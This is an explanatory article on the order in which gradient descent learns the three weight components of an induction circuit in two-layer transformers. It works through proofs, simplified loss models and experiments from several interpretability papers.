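# Which part of an induction head gradient descent learns first in a two-layer transformer

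## The three parts of an induction head and what "learned first" can mean

An induction head is a component of a transformer that continues patterns from earlier in the input. If the input contains "a b" and a later appears again, the induction head raises the probability that the model predicts b next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found and named induction heads in small transformers with two layers of attention. They worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which token tends to follow which doesn't help. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

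Gradient descent trains the model by measuring its error on examples and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. An induction head works only if three sets of weights across two layers have the right values. The head's abrupt formation does not show which set reaches the right values first, and researchers have reached different answers.

Olsson and colleagues mostly use "induction head" for the second-layer half of the mechanism, while Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use it for both halves together. Here, "induction circuit" means the whole two-layer mechanism, and "induction head" means only its second-layer head.

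### Inside a two-layer transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some small experiments, single characters. It turns each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and the models discussed here add a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for every position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. At the end, the model uses an unembedding matrix to compare the stream with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each one a score as the possible next token.

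Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each position. It scores every position up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, applies one more linear map, called the output map, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine only where a head reads from, while values and the output map determine only what it moves. The induction circuit splits into parts in the same way.

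Gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the correct token, ln 2 (about 0.69) when it splits the probability evenly between that token and one other, and ln 65 (about 4.17) when it spreads the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65 characters.

### The circuit on five tokens

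In the input "c a b d a", the right continuation is b, because b followed the first a. A single attention layer has trouble predicting this because the b at position 3 and the a at position 5 start out with nothing in common in their streams, so a head at position 5 has no basis for attending to that b rather than the d beside it. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer models on synthetic text in which a few "trigger" tokens always had the same successor within one sequence and a different one in the next. One layer reached about 55% accuracy on those successors. Two layers reached over 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied.

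The two-layer solution starts with the previous-token memory, the first-layer key-query weights that make each position attend to the one before it. The first-layer head copies the previous token's information, so position 3 holds b plus a tag that records "a came before". The table lists what each position holds after this step. For comparison, its last column gives how much of the copied mixture would be a if the first-layer head had learned nothing and averaged all the tokens up to that position.

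| Position | Token | Carried by a trained first layer | Share of a in an untrained first layer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c (no earlier position exists) | 0 |
| 2 | a | c | 1/2 |
| 3 | b | a | 1/3 |
| 4 | d | b | 1/4 |
| 5 | a | d | 2/5 |

The matching memory consists of the second-layer key-query weights. At position 5 it compares the current token, a, with the carried tokens in the third column. Only position 3 carries a, so the induction head attends there. Position 2 holds a as its own token but carries c, so it does not match. Elhage and colleagues call this shift of the keys by one token the central trick of the mechanism. The head then retrieves b from position 3, and the output memory maps the vector for b onto the output vector for b, which raises the score of b as the next token.

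Removing each of the three parts on its own makes the model fail in a different way. Without the output memory, the induction head still attends to position 3 and retrieves b, but the unembedding matrix doesn't map the retrieved vector to the right token, so the prediction is no better than a random guess over the vocabulary.

Without the matching memory, the second layer averages over all five positions and retrieves two fifths a and one fifth each of b, c and d. The output memory turns that mixture into a guess among the tokens in the context, with a the most likely. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar kind of guessing in trained models. The models had to label a picture after seeing two labelled examples, and for a long stretch of training they chose at random between the two labels in the context. This gave them 50%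 accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five possible labels.

If the previous-token memory is missing, matching uses the last column of the table, where a's share is largest at positions 2 and 5, which both hold a. The model therefore tends to predict a, incorrectly, even though the other two parts work correctly. Bietti and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their own model.

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into five steps: attending to the previous token, copying it forward, routing the right parts of the stream into the second head, matching, and copying to the output. They group these into three subcircuits that correspond to the three parts, except that their first subcircuit includes copying forward as well as attending. Whether copying forward has to be learned depends on the model. Bietti and colleagues use a fixed random matrix for it, which works because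 the carried tag only has to be recognisable.

### Weight matrices as stores of pairs

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, which explains why a random tag is recognisable and what it means for a weight matrix to store information. In d dimensions, two random vectors of length about 1 typically have a dot product of magnitude around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 for d = 128, the size that Bietti and colleagues mostly use. Multiplying one of the vectors by a random matrix gives a new vector that is also nearly orthogonal to both.

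Now suppose a matrix should return $v_1$ for the input $u_1$, $v_2$ for $u_2$, and so on. It is enough to add up the outer products of the pairs:

$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by $u_1$ gives $v_1$ times the dot product of $u_1$ with itself, which is about 1, plus every other $v_i$ times a number close to 0. The result is roughly $v_1$, the partner of $u_1$, with some noise. A matrix used this way is an associative memory. It also works on the residual stream, where every vector is a sum of several embeddings, because the parts of the sum that the matrix has not stored contribute only noise.

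Ordinary gradient descent produces matrices of this form. Bietti and colleagues show that, for one matrix between fixed embeddings, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of outer products, each weighted by the model's probability for a token minus the token's true probability. Each step therefore strengthens pairs whose token the model gave too little probability and weakens pairs whose token it gave too much.

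To read the induction circuit off the weights, they simplify the transformer until each part sits in one matrix. They fix the embeddings and most other matrices at random values, merge queries and keys, and leave three matrices of the circuit to learn. In the notation below, $p_t$ is the embedding of position t, $w_E(k)$ the input embedding of token k, and $w_U(k)$ its output vector. The matrices $W_O^1 W_V^1$ and $W_V^2$ are fixed random maps, which supply the tags. The target for the previous-token memory is

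$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

It pairs each position with the one before it and ignores the tokens. The matching memory should pair each trigger token with its own tagged copy:

$$W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)^\top$$

Here Q is the set of tokens that can act as triggers. The target for the output memory pairs each retrieved token with the matching entry in the vocabulary:

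$$W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top$$

Near-orthogonality also determines what a head does before training. With random key-query weights, the score between a query and a key of length 1 is again only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any two tokens. At d = 128, the softmax turns these scores into attention weights that are mostly within about 10% of an equal share. If the key-query weights start at exactly zero, the shares are exactly equal, which is called uniform attention. An untrained head therefore returns roughly the average of everything visible to it. In the example, the untrained second layer already retrieves b at one fifth strength, and the untrained first layer already leaves a trace of a at position 3.

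Muşat and colleagues reduce each part further, to a single number. In their task, the input is a list of N item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one of the items, and the model has to return that item's label. They prove that if all weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, the $28D^2$ weights of a two-layer model with embeddings of size D can only move along 19 directions. In their experiments, three of the 19 grew large, and a model restricted to those three learned in almost the same way and slightly faster.

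Of the three numbers, α is how strongly each label attends to the item before it (previous-token memory), β is how strongly the final item attends to the label that carries a copy of it (matching memory), and γ is how strongly the retrieved label reaches the output (output memory). A matrix can be correct for some pairs and wrong for others, but a scalar multiplies all its pairs at once, so only their overall strength can vary.

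### Four meanings of "learned first"

In the simplest sense, the part learned first is the one whose weights change fastest at the start of training. For α, β and γ, this means comparing their derivatives, and Muşat and colleagues bound the speed of each scalar in the period before any of them has grown large. A weight that starts quickly may not finish early, because it can stall until another part has developed.

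Most statements about order concern which part passes a threshold first. Muşat and colleagues define the emergence time of a scalar as the first moment it reaches 1/2. Larger models have no such scalars, so studies of them score the attention patterns of heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which covers three language models with about a billion active parameters each, dates a head to the first saved checkpoint at which its selectivity for a pattern exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is 50 times for induction heads and more than 100 times for previous-token heads, so the two dates are based on different standards. The dates also depend on which checkpoints are available. In one of the three models, the induction function was already present at the first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so anything that happened earlier cannot be observed.

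Bietti and colleagues ask a different question of a matrix: does it hold the right pairs? Their recall score takes every intended pair (i, j) in a target memory, feeds $u_i$ into the learned matrix $\hat{W}$, and checks whether $v_j$ scores higher than every other candidate. The score is the share of pairs that pass:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^\top \hat{W} u_i = j\Big\}$$

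where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of intended pairs. Only the ranking counts. Multiply $\hat{W}$ by a hundred, or divide it by a hundred, and R stays the same. A matching memory at one hundredth of its target strength could score a perfect 1 while the softmax, fed with differences of about 0.01, still spread attention almost evenly. By the recall score such a part has been learned; by a threshold on its strength it has hardly begun.

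Finally, a part may come first by being the first to affect the loss. This depends on the other parts as much as on the part itself. A perfect previous-token memory beneath an untrained second layer does not improve the prediction after "c a b d a", because nothing downstream uses the information it carries. An output memory alone helps a little, since it narrows the guess to tokens in the context. Researchers look for such effects by comparing loss curves with the strength of each part, or by switching a part off and measuring how much worse the model predicts. The timing of the second test matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of models, notes that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint.

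Researchers have studied this question under two training regimes. Joint training updates all three parts from the start, while staged training, in an experiment or a proof, updates one part at a time and holds the others fixed. This work has produced three candidate answers. In top-down order, which Bietti and colleagues report, the model learns the output memory first, then the matching memory, then the previous-token memory. In bottom-up order, it learns the previous-token memory before the matching memory. The third answer is that the parts develop together, as in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), where previous-token heads and induction heads formed at the same point in training, just as the loss fell. Bottom-up order doesn't specify when the output memory is learned, so it contradicts top-down order only about which of the two key-query memories comes first.

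## The case for top-down order when all parts train together

Bietti and colleagues report top-down order in models trained on their synthetic text, but in one of their experiments they froze some of the circuit's three matrices for the first 300 iterations, which controlled when those matrices could start learning. The case for top-down order is stronger if the order also appears in a model where every part can change from the first step. Muşat and colleagues make this case most completely, in a proof they posted in November 2025 and revised in January 2026. Their model follows the full top-down order. Two earlier studies, on different tasks, support parts of it.

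### From 28D² weights to three numbers

Muşat and colleagues train on sequences of N item-label pairs and a repeated item. They draw new random vectors for each sequence, so the model cannot memorise which label goes with which item. They also give each pair a random position vector. The item carries this vector unchanged, and the label carries a copy with its two halves swapped. A first-layer head that learns the swap can find the item that belongs to a label, which is what the previous-token memory does in this setup. The loss is the squared distance between the model's output vector and the correct label.

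This model appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so a position holds 2D numbers at the start, 4D after the first attention layer and 8D after the second. Copied information never overlaps with what the position already held. Muşat and colleagues compare this to an ordinary stream with so many dimensions that all its vectors are almost orthogonal. They also drop the value and output maps inside the layers, which leaves one key-query matrix per layer, with 4D² weights in the first and 16D² in the second, and a final linear map with 8D² weights.

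The reduction to 19 numbers follows from symmetry. Applying the same rotation to every item and label vector leaves the data unchanged on average, so the average gradient must also stay the same. But the rotation acts on the gradient too, and the only matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity. Each block of weights that links content to content therefore has one free number. Blocks that link content to position must be zero, because content and position can rotate independently. Blocks that link position to position have two free numbers, a multiple of the identity and a multiple of the swap. This gives 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the final map. All-zero weights have this form, and every gradient step preserves it.

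The proof assumes that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. Muşat and colleagues also trained the model on random batches, and its final weights still had the predicted form. The model learns just as well when only α, β and γ can change, so the other 16 numbers don't help the circuit form, at least in this model. It is therefore reasonable to study the order in which the model learns α, β and γ while ignoring the other numbers.

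An ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, trained with cross-entropy on eight pairs per sequence, ended up with the same three links, so the mechanism isn't an artefact of the unusual architecture either. The team shows only the final weights from this run, though, so it is no evidence about the order in which the links formed.

### Why γ grows before β, and β before α

Once only three numbers can change, the loss has a short formula. Let s be the ratio between the attention that the final item gives to the correct label and the attention it gives to any other position:

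$$s = \exp\left(\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right)$$

The fraction in the exponent is the share of first-layer attention that the correct label gives to its own item. The correct label's share of second-layer attention is $q = s/(s+2N-1)$, and the other 2N − 1 positions split the rest equally. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma q)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2(1-q)^2}{2N-1}$$

The first term measures how far the output falls short of the correct label, and the second measures how much of the other vectors it contains. All three numbers start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Muşat and colleagues prove that, when N is large enough, γ passes 1/2 first, then β, then α. The times grow in proportion to N for γ and to N² for both β and α. For large N, and as long as α and β are not yet large, the derivatives in the proof simplify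 to

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

γ can start at once. With uniform attention the second layer retrieves the average of all 2N vectors in the list, and the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of this average. Passing a little of the average to the output already gives a lower loss than returning zero. The benefit shrinks as the list gets longer, which explains the factor 1/N.

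β has to wait for γ, because changing where the second layer looks has no effect on the loss while the output map is zero. Once γ has grown, β can use the trace of the item that uniform first-layer attention leaves at the correct label. The trace has strength of about 1/(2N), and the shift of attention that it allows changes only one vector among 2N. Together these give β a rate of order 1/N².

α has to wait for β. Improving what the label carries is pointless if the second layer doesn't use it, and so the rate of α is the rate of β multiplied by β itself. This makes α very slow at first and then faster than β once β exceeds 1. The main text's sketch of the proof gives α a rate that vanishes relative to 1/N², but the full proof has a lower bound of about 1/(8N²) at this stage, which the N² time for α requires.

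Solving the simplified equations gives rough times of 0.69N for γ, 0.96N² for β and 1.7N² for α. With 100 pairs, that is about 70, 10,000 and 17,000 units of time. The gap between γ and β widens as N grows, but α takes about 1.8 times as long as β for any N, so the β-before-α part of the top-down order is much less pronounced.

The theorem also assumes that all items, labels and position vectors have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, which is possible only if D is at least 2N. The repeated item must always come from the last pair, so that the correct label's position is the only one that carries that item. An item from earlier in the list would leave traces at every later position. The model still cannot use a fixed rule such as "return the last label", because the position vectors are random and don't indicate which pair is last.

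Muşat and colleagues also do not let positions attend to themselves, which ordinary transformers allow. With self-attention, the last item's position would carry a share of 1/(2N−1) of that item, slightly more than the 1/(2N) at its label. The growing match would then draw attention to the item as well as to the label. β would still grow, since the label carries more of the item than a typical position, but the formula for s would no longer hold.

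In simulations under these assumptions, with D = 256 and a range of values for N, the emergence times agreed with the theorem and the total time approached a quadratic curve. However, the simulations used a threshold of 0.1 instead of 1/2 for α and β, to make the separation easier to see. According to the simplified equations, this raises the ratio between the two times from about 1.8 to more than 4.

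The threshold of 1/2 also means something different for γ than for the other two numbers. At γ = 1/2, the output map is halfway to its best value for uniform attention. At α = 1/2 with 100 pairs, 0.8% of the correct label's first-layer attention goes to its item, compared with 0.5% before training. Muşat and colleagues say in-context learning (using information from the input without changing the weights) is present once all three numbers exceed 1/2. At that moment, the loss in this example has fallen only from 1 to about 0.995.

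A different measure can even reverse the order of the two key-query memories. Dividing the exact derivative of α by that of β gives a relation that holds along the whole path from zero. It doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows directly from the paper's equations:

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

With 100 pairs, the correct label gives half its first-layer attention to its own item when α is about 5.3. According to the relation, β is then about 3.5, and the second layer gives the correct label only 3% of its attention. If we date each head by when its attention reaches 50%, the previous-token head therefore forms before the induction head. The weights of the matching memory start to grow first, but the attention pattern of the previous-token memory becomes sharp first because the match depends on the first layer's output. The theorem establishes top-down order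 for the growth of small weights, not for when the attention patterns become sharp.

### Markov chains and the second layer's head start

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the previous one, according to a table of transition probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a new table, so to predict well, a model has to count how often each token followed the current one earlier in the sequence. An induction circuit can do this if it spreads its attention over all the earlier matches. A simpler strategy, the unigram solution, counts how often each token has appeared and ignores the order.

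The team trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with two or three distinct tokens. The loss dropped quickly to that of the unigram solution and stayed near it for a long time. It then dropped again, almost to the best possible level, as the induction circuit formed. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages at somewhat different times. One-layer models never did better than the unigram solution, even with eight times as much training.

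To find out what happens inside, Edelman and colleagues stripped the model down to a vector v and a matrix $W_k$. At position p, the score for token i as the next token is

$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{t'=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\{x_{t'}=i\}\,\sum_{j=1}^{t'} v_j\, W_k[x_p,\, x_{t'-j+1}]$$

To score token i, the model checks every earlier position that holds i. It uses $W_k$ to compare the token j − 1 steps before that position with the current token, and weights the result by $v_j$. If $v_2$ = 1, all other entries of v are 0, and $W_k$ is the identity, the score is the number of times i has followed the current token. If $v_1$ = 1, all other entries of v are 0, and $W_k$ contains only ones, the score is the number of times i has occurred, which is the unigram solution. So $v_2$ is the previous-token memory and the diagonal of $W_k$ is the matching memory. The counts serve directly as scores, so the output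 memory is correct from the start and does not need to be learned.

The calculation assumes two distinct tokens and that every entry of v and $W_k$ starts at the same constant. It uses a margin loss, which penalises the model unless the right token scores higher than each alternative by a set amount. In the first gradient step, the diagonal of $W_k$ grows about four times as much as the other entries, so the second layer begins to favour matching tokens.

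The first layer gets no such guidance. When every entry of $W_k$ is the same, the token found by looking back makes no difference to the comparison. The gain of $v_j$ then depends only on how many positions are far enough along to look back j − 1 steps, and it is proportional to (t − j + 1)(t − j + 2)/2 for sequences of length t. At t = 100, that gives 5,050 for the current token and 4,950 for the one before it. The first step thus slightly favours looking at the current token, which pushes the model toward the unigram solution. $v_2$ overtakes the other entries only in the second step, when $W_k$ already favours matches, provided the sequence is long.

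Edelman and colleagues also plot a simulation of this small model in which $W_k$ starts at zero and $v$ starts at a uniform positive value. With these starting values, $W_k$ has to move first, because the score multiplies $v$ by $W_k$ and $v$ cannot move while $W_k$ is zero. The calculation with equal starting values is better evidence, since both parts can move from the start and only $W_k$ moves in a useful direction.

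They also prove that two gradient steps are enough to reach the right solution under special conditions. The first step uses the original data. The second uses only chains in which both tokens are equally common overall, so counting them doesn't help, and in which the probability of repeating a token is close to 1/2. The second step also applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights, at full strength. This erases the old values of both parts before the new gradient is added.

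The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the learning rate. In the formal theorem, the first step uses the smaller rate, of order 1/t², and the second uses a rate of order 1/t. The gradient of $W_k$ is about t times that of v, so at the smaller rate $W_k$ changes noticeably while v hardly moves. This is joint training in a sense, because both parts can learn in both steps. But the procedure depends on changing the data and erasing old weights as much as on the gradients.

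For the real transformers, Edelman and colleagues call the evidence that the second layer is learned first "not so clear". Attention patterns can't show which layer came first because, as they point out, the second layer can have almost its final weights and still produce a pattern very different from its final one if the first layer is less fully trained.

The small model also gives more indirect evidence for top-down order. In the second step, v grows at every even entry, including $v_2$, by amounts that shrink geometrically. In the symmetric case, where both tokens are equally common, looking back j − 1 steps helps in proportion to λ^j, where λ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly a chain tends to repeat or alternate. Averaging over many chains cancels the odd powers and leaves the even ones. This pattern depends on $W_k$ already favouring matches. The transformers' first-layer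 position weights showed the same alternation shortly before the second drop in loss, as one would expect if a partly trained matching memory were guiding the first layer. The team did not test this explanation by intervening on either layer.

The unigram solution seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains where token counts give no information, the long plateau mostly disappeared, and the models learned faster even when tested on the original chains. In the small model, the strong early push toward the current token also vanishes on such data.

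### Nested logits and a slow start at the output

The Markov-chain calculation cannot show whether the output memory is learned first, because in that small model it is correct from the start. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained all three parts together from random weights. The task again consists of item-label pairs and a repeated item, but the model must choose the label from a fixed set of L. The network has two attention layers followed by a three-layer classifier and is trained with cross-entropy loss. The standard setting has eight pairs and 32 labels.

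Accuracy on new items rose slowly for a long time and then jumped. To see what changed, Reddy tracked four measures in six runs:

- how often the network predicts any label that occurs in the input;
- how much attention the final item gives to the labels as a group;
- how much first-layer attention tokens give to the token before them;
- how much attention the final item gives to the correct label.

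The two general measures, for predicting and attending to labels in the input, rose during the slow phase. By then the network had learned to guess among the eight labels present, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump. The classifier had therefore learned to turn retrieved labels into predictions well before the rest of the circuit worked, which supports the claim that the output memory comes first in a randomly initialized network. The order of the two key-query memories remains unclear because their attention patterns appeared together.

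Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a three-parameter model and kept the trainable classifier. One parameter sets the attention to the previous token, another sets the strength of the match, and the last sets how much more the final item attends to labels in general than to items. The four measures behaved much as in the full network, although the jump came earlier and shortened the slow phase. Fixing the last parameter at zero did not prevent the jump or change the measures for the other two parameters. So the induction circuit can form without the second layer first learning to attend to labels in general.

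Another experiment used only eight labels in total, so every label occurred in every sequence and guessing among the labels in the input was no better than chance. Only two of six runs of the three-parameter model then found the right solution, while the other four learned slowly and settled on a worse one. The full network also learned reliably when there were more labels than pairs, but unreliably when the numbers were equal. Early learning at the output therefore seems to help the attention layers learn, rather than just happening first.

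To explain this, Reddy wrote down a simplified loss with one number for each part. With α, β and γ for the same parts as before, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}$$

A logit is a score that goes into a softmax. The logits here are nested. The logit α sets the first layer's attention, which feeds into the logit y. The logit y sets the second layer's attention, which feeds into the output logits z and z'. The logit z separates the correct label from the other labels in the input, and z' separates it from labels that are not in the input.

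When all three numbers are zero, the loss falls with γ at a rate of (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or about 0.04 in the standard setting. β has no gradient there because γ multiplies everything β affects, and α has none because β multiplies everything α affects. Simulated gradient descent from zero learned the three numbers in sequence. γ rose gradually until the loss suddenly became steep, and then α and β grew quickly. If L equals N, the gradient of γ at zero also vanishes, and zero becomes a saddle point. A small push then determines whether training reaches the solution or drifts toward the worse alternative, which fits the failed runs.

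The relation between α and β from the item-label proof also holds in Reddy's formula, with N in place of 2N − 2. With eight pairs, the first layer reaches half attention on the right item when the second layer gives the correct label about 17% of its attention, up from 6% at the start. So although β starts first, the second layer never has a finished match for long while the first layer is untrained. This is compatible with Reddy's measurements of the full network, where both patterns emerged at the jump.

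Reddy mentions that the slow phase might disappear in models that use the same matrix for input embeddings and the unembedding, as many language models do. Sharing the matrix could align retrieved tokens with the right outputs before any training. Much of the output memory would then already exist, so it would not need to be learned first.

### Where the three studies agree

The studies use overlapping symbols for different parts, and Reddy's α is the matching memory. The table uses each study's own notation.

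| Part | Muşat and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues | Reddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token memory | α | $v_2$ | $β_1$ |
| Matching memory | β | diagonal of $W_k$ | α |
| Output memory | γ | correct from the start, not trained | ξ in the simplified loss, the classifier in the networks |

Reddy's remaining parameter, $β_2$, is the general preference for labels and has no counterpart in the circuit.

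In all three simplified models, the matching memory gets a useful gradient before the previous-token memory does, because the first layer can only learn what to carry forward once the second layer treats some carried tokens differently from others. Reddy also finds that the output memory comes before both, as do Muşat and colleagues. Edelman and colleagues leave the output memory out of the comparison, so their result is consistent with top-down order but doesn't test its first step.

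How far this carries over depends on the starting weights. In the item-label proof and in Reddy's simplified loss, every part starts at zero, and in the Markov-chain calculation all entries start equal, so none of these models contains an accidental match that the first layer could build on. Random starting weights, which work from 2026 examines, do contain such matches. Reddy's full networks started from random weights, and in them only the early learning at the output stood out clearly from the rest.

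## Proofs that train the first attention layer before the second

When every weight starts at zero, the first layer gets no gradient until the second layer has begun to match tokens. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) avoid this problem by initializing the second layer to match tokens weakly. They freeze the second layer while they train the first to attend to the right earlier positions, and then they train the second. They prove that for long sequences the trained circuit predicts almost as well as possible.

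Three later papers prove similar results with the same kind of staged training. In all four papers, the researchers chose which layer to train first, so the proofs show that the first layer can learn early, but not that it does so when both layers are trained together.

### A weak match that stays fixed

In the task, a hidden graph gives each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each training sequence has its own table π, where π(s′|s) is the probability of token s′ at a position whose parent holds s. A token at a position without a parent comes from μ, the long-run token frequencies under π. The last token is uniformly random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under π. The graph is the same for every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights, but it has to estimate π from the context.

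If every position's parent is the position before it, the sequence is a Markov chain like those of Edelman and colleagues, and the same induction circuit solves the task. If only the even positions have parents, and each parent is still the position before, the task resembles learning from item-label pairs.

The model appends each layer's output to the stream, as in the work of Muşat and colleagues. Nichani and colleagues first trained all of its weights together and looked at which blocks grew. Their proof keeps two trainable matrices:

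- $A^{(1)}$ sets how much each position attends to each earlier one, so it is the previous-token memory (or, for other graphs, a "parent memory").
- $A^{(2)}$ compares the final token with the tokens that the first layer carried, so it is the matching memory.

The output map is fixed and passes the retrieved token straight to the prediction. The output memory is therefore complete before training begins.

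$A^{(1)}$ starts at zero, which gives uniform attention. $A^{(2)}$ starts at $\beta_0 I$, where $\beta_0$ is a small positive number and $I$ is the identity matrix, so each token matches itself slightly better than any other token. Gradient descent changes only $A^{(1)}$ for a set number of steps, and then only $A^{(2)}$.

### How the first-layer gradient finds the parent

Suppose position i moves a little of its first-layer attention to an earlier position j, so that it carries more of the token $s_j$. Because of the weak match, the second layer then attends slightly more to position i whenever $s_j$ equals the final token, which raises the predicted probability of $s_i$. This lowers the loss if $s_i$ is a likely successor of the final token. Moving attention to j therefore helps if $s_i$ tends to be a token that π makes unusually likely after $s_j$.

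Averaging over sequences turns this into a score for each pair of positions:

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1$$

The fraction is how many times likelier s′ is after s than it is in general. For an alphabet of S tokens and a long sequence of length T, the first-layer gradient for position i is approximately

$$\nabla_{A_i^{(1)}}\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,J\,g_i$$

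Here J is the derivative of the softmax. It subtracts the attention-weighted average score from each score and multiplies each result by the attention its position already receives.

In an example with two tokens, the sequences come from a Markov chain. In half of them, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. Both tokens are equally common, so μ is 1/2 for each. In a repeating sequence, the fraction in the score is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for two equal tokens and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for two different ones. The tokens at positions 3 and 4 are equal with probability 0.9, so the score of position 3 for position 4 is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, which shows where position 4 should attend.

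| Position attended to | Score in repeating sequences | Score in alternating sequences | Average score | First change in weight, in units of $\beta_0/(ST)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | +0.037 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.066 |
| 3 (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.094 |
| 4 (itself) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.066 |

With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds the amounts in the last column. The parent gains the most, and its score stays the highest throughout the first stage, so its lead grows until it receives almost all the attention.

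Nichani and colleagues prove that this happens for any graph in which each position has at most one parent. For the parent, the score equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens. This is a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when the tokens are independent:

$$I_{\chi^2}(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y}\frac{P(x,y)^2}{P(x)\,P(y)} - 1$$

For any other earlier position $j$, the score is at most the average of two mutual informations, one between $s_i$ and its parent and one between $s_i$ and $s_j$. Any information $s_j$ carries about $s_i$ passes through the parent, and some of it is lost, so the second mutual information is smaller than the first and the parent has the highest score. If a position has no parent, all its scores are about zero and its attention stays uniform.

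The gradient equals the mutual information only for the parent. In the example, the tokens at positions 2 and 4 are dependent, with a χ² mutual information of about 0.41. But position 2 has an average score of zero, because carrying its token helps in repeating sequences as much as it hurts in alternating ones.

The result also depends on the proof's assumption that, averaged over all tables, every token is equally likely to follow any other. If every sequence in the example were of the repeating kind, position 4 would score 0.80 for attending to itself and 0.64 for attending to its parent. The first layer would then learn to carry the current token instead of the previous one.

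A position k steps back has a score of $\lambda^{k+1}$, where λ is 0.8 in repeating sequences and −0.8 in alternating ones. Edelman and colleagues found the same powers of λ, but only after their small model had learned to favour matches. Nichani and colleagues start with a model that already favours matches.

### What would happen if both layers could move

With the second layer frozen, the first-layer gradient favours each position's parent at every step, so the proof can follow it through the whole stage. If both layers were trained at once, each layer's gradient would keep changing with the other's weights. When the second stage begins, the first layer already places at least 1 − O(1/T) of each position's attention on its parent. By symmetry, the proof then has to track only one number, the strength of the match, which grows to the order of log T for a Markov chain.

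The factor $\beta_0$ in the first-layer gradient shows the limit of this result. If $\beta_0$ were zero, the first layer would learn nothing. The matching memory does not face the same obstacle. While the match strength β is small, the calculation behind the gradient also gives an approximate loss:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - \frac{\beta}{ST}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss with uniform second-layer attention, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of first-layer attention that position i gives to position j. The derivative with respect to β does not contain β. Under uniform first-layer attention, position 4 in the example contributes its average score, 0.26, to the gradient of β, in units of 1/(ST). The largest first-layer change for the same position is $0.094\beta_0$, or about 0.001 if $\beta_0$ is 0.01. The other positions don't cancel position 4's contribution,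 because no position in this example has a negative average score. If both layers trained at the same learning rate, the match would start to grow first.

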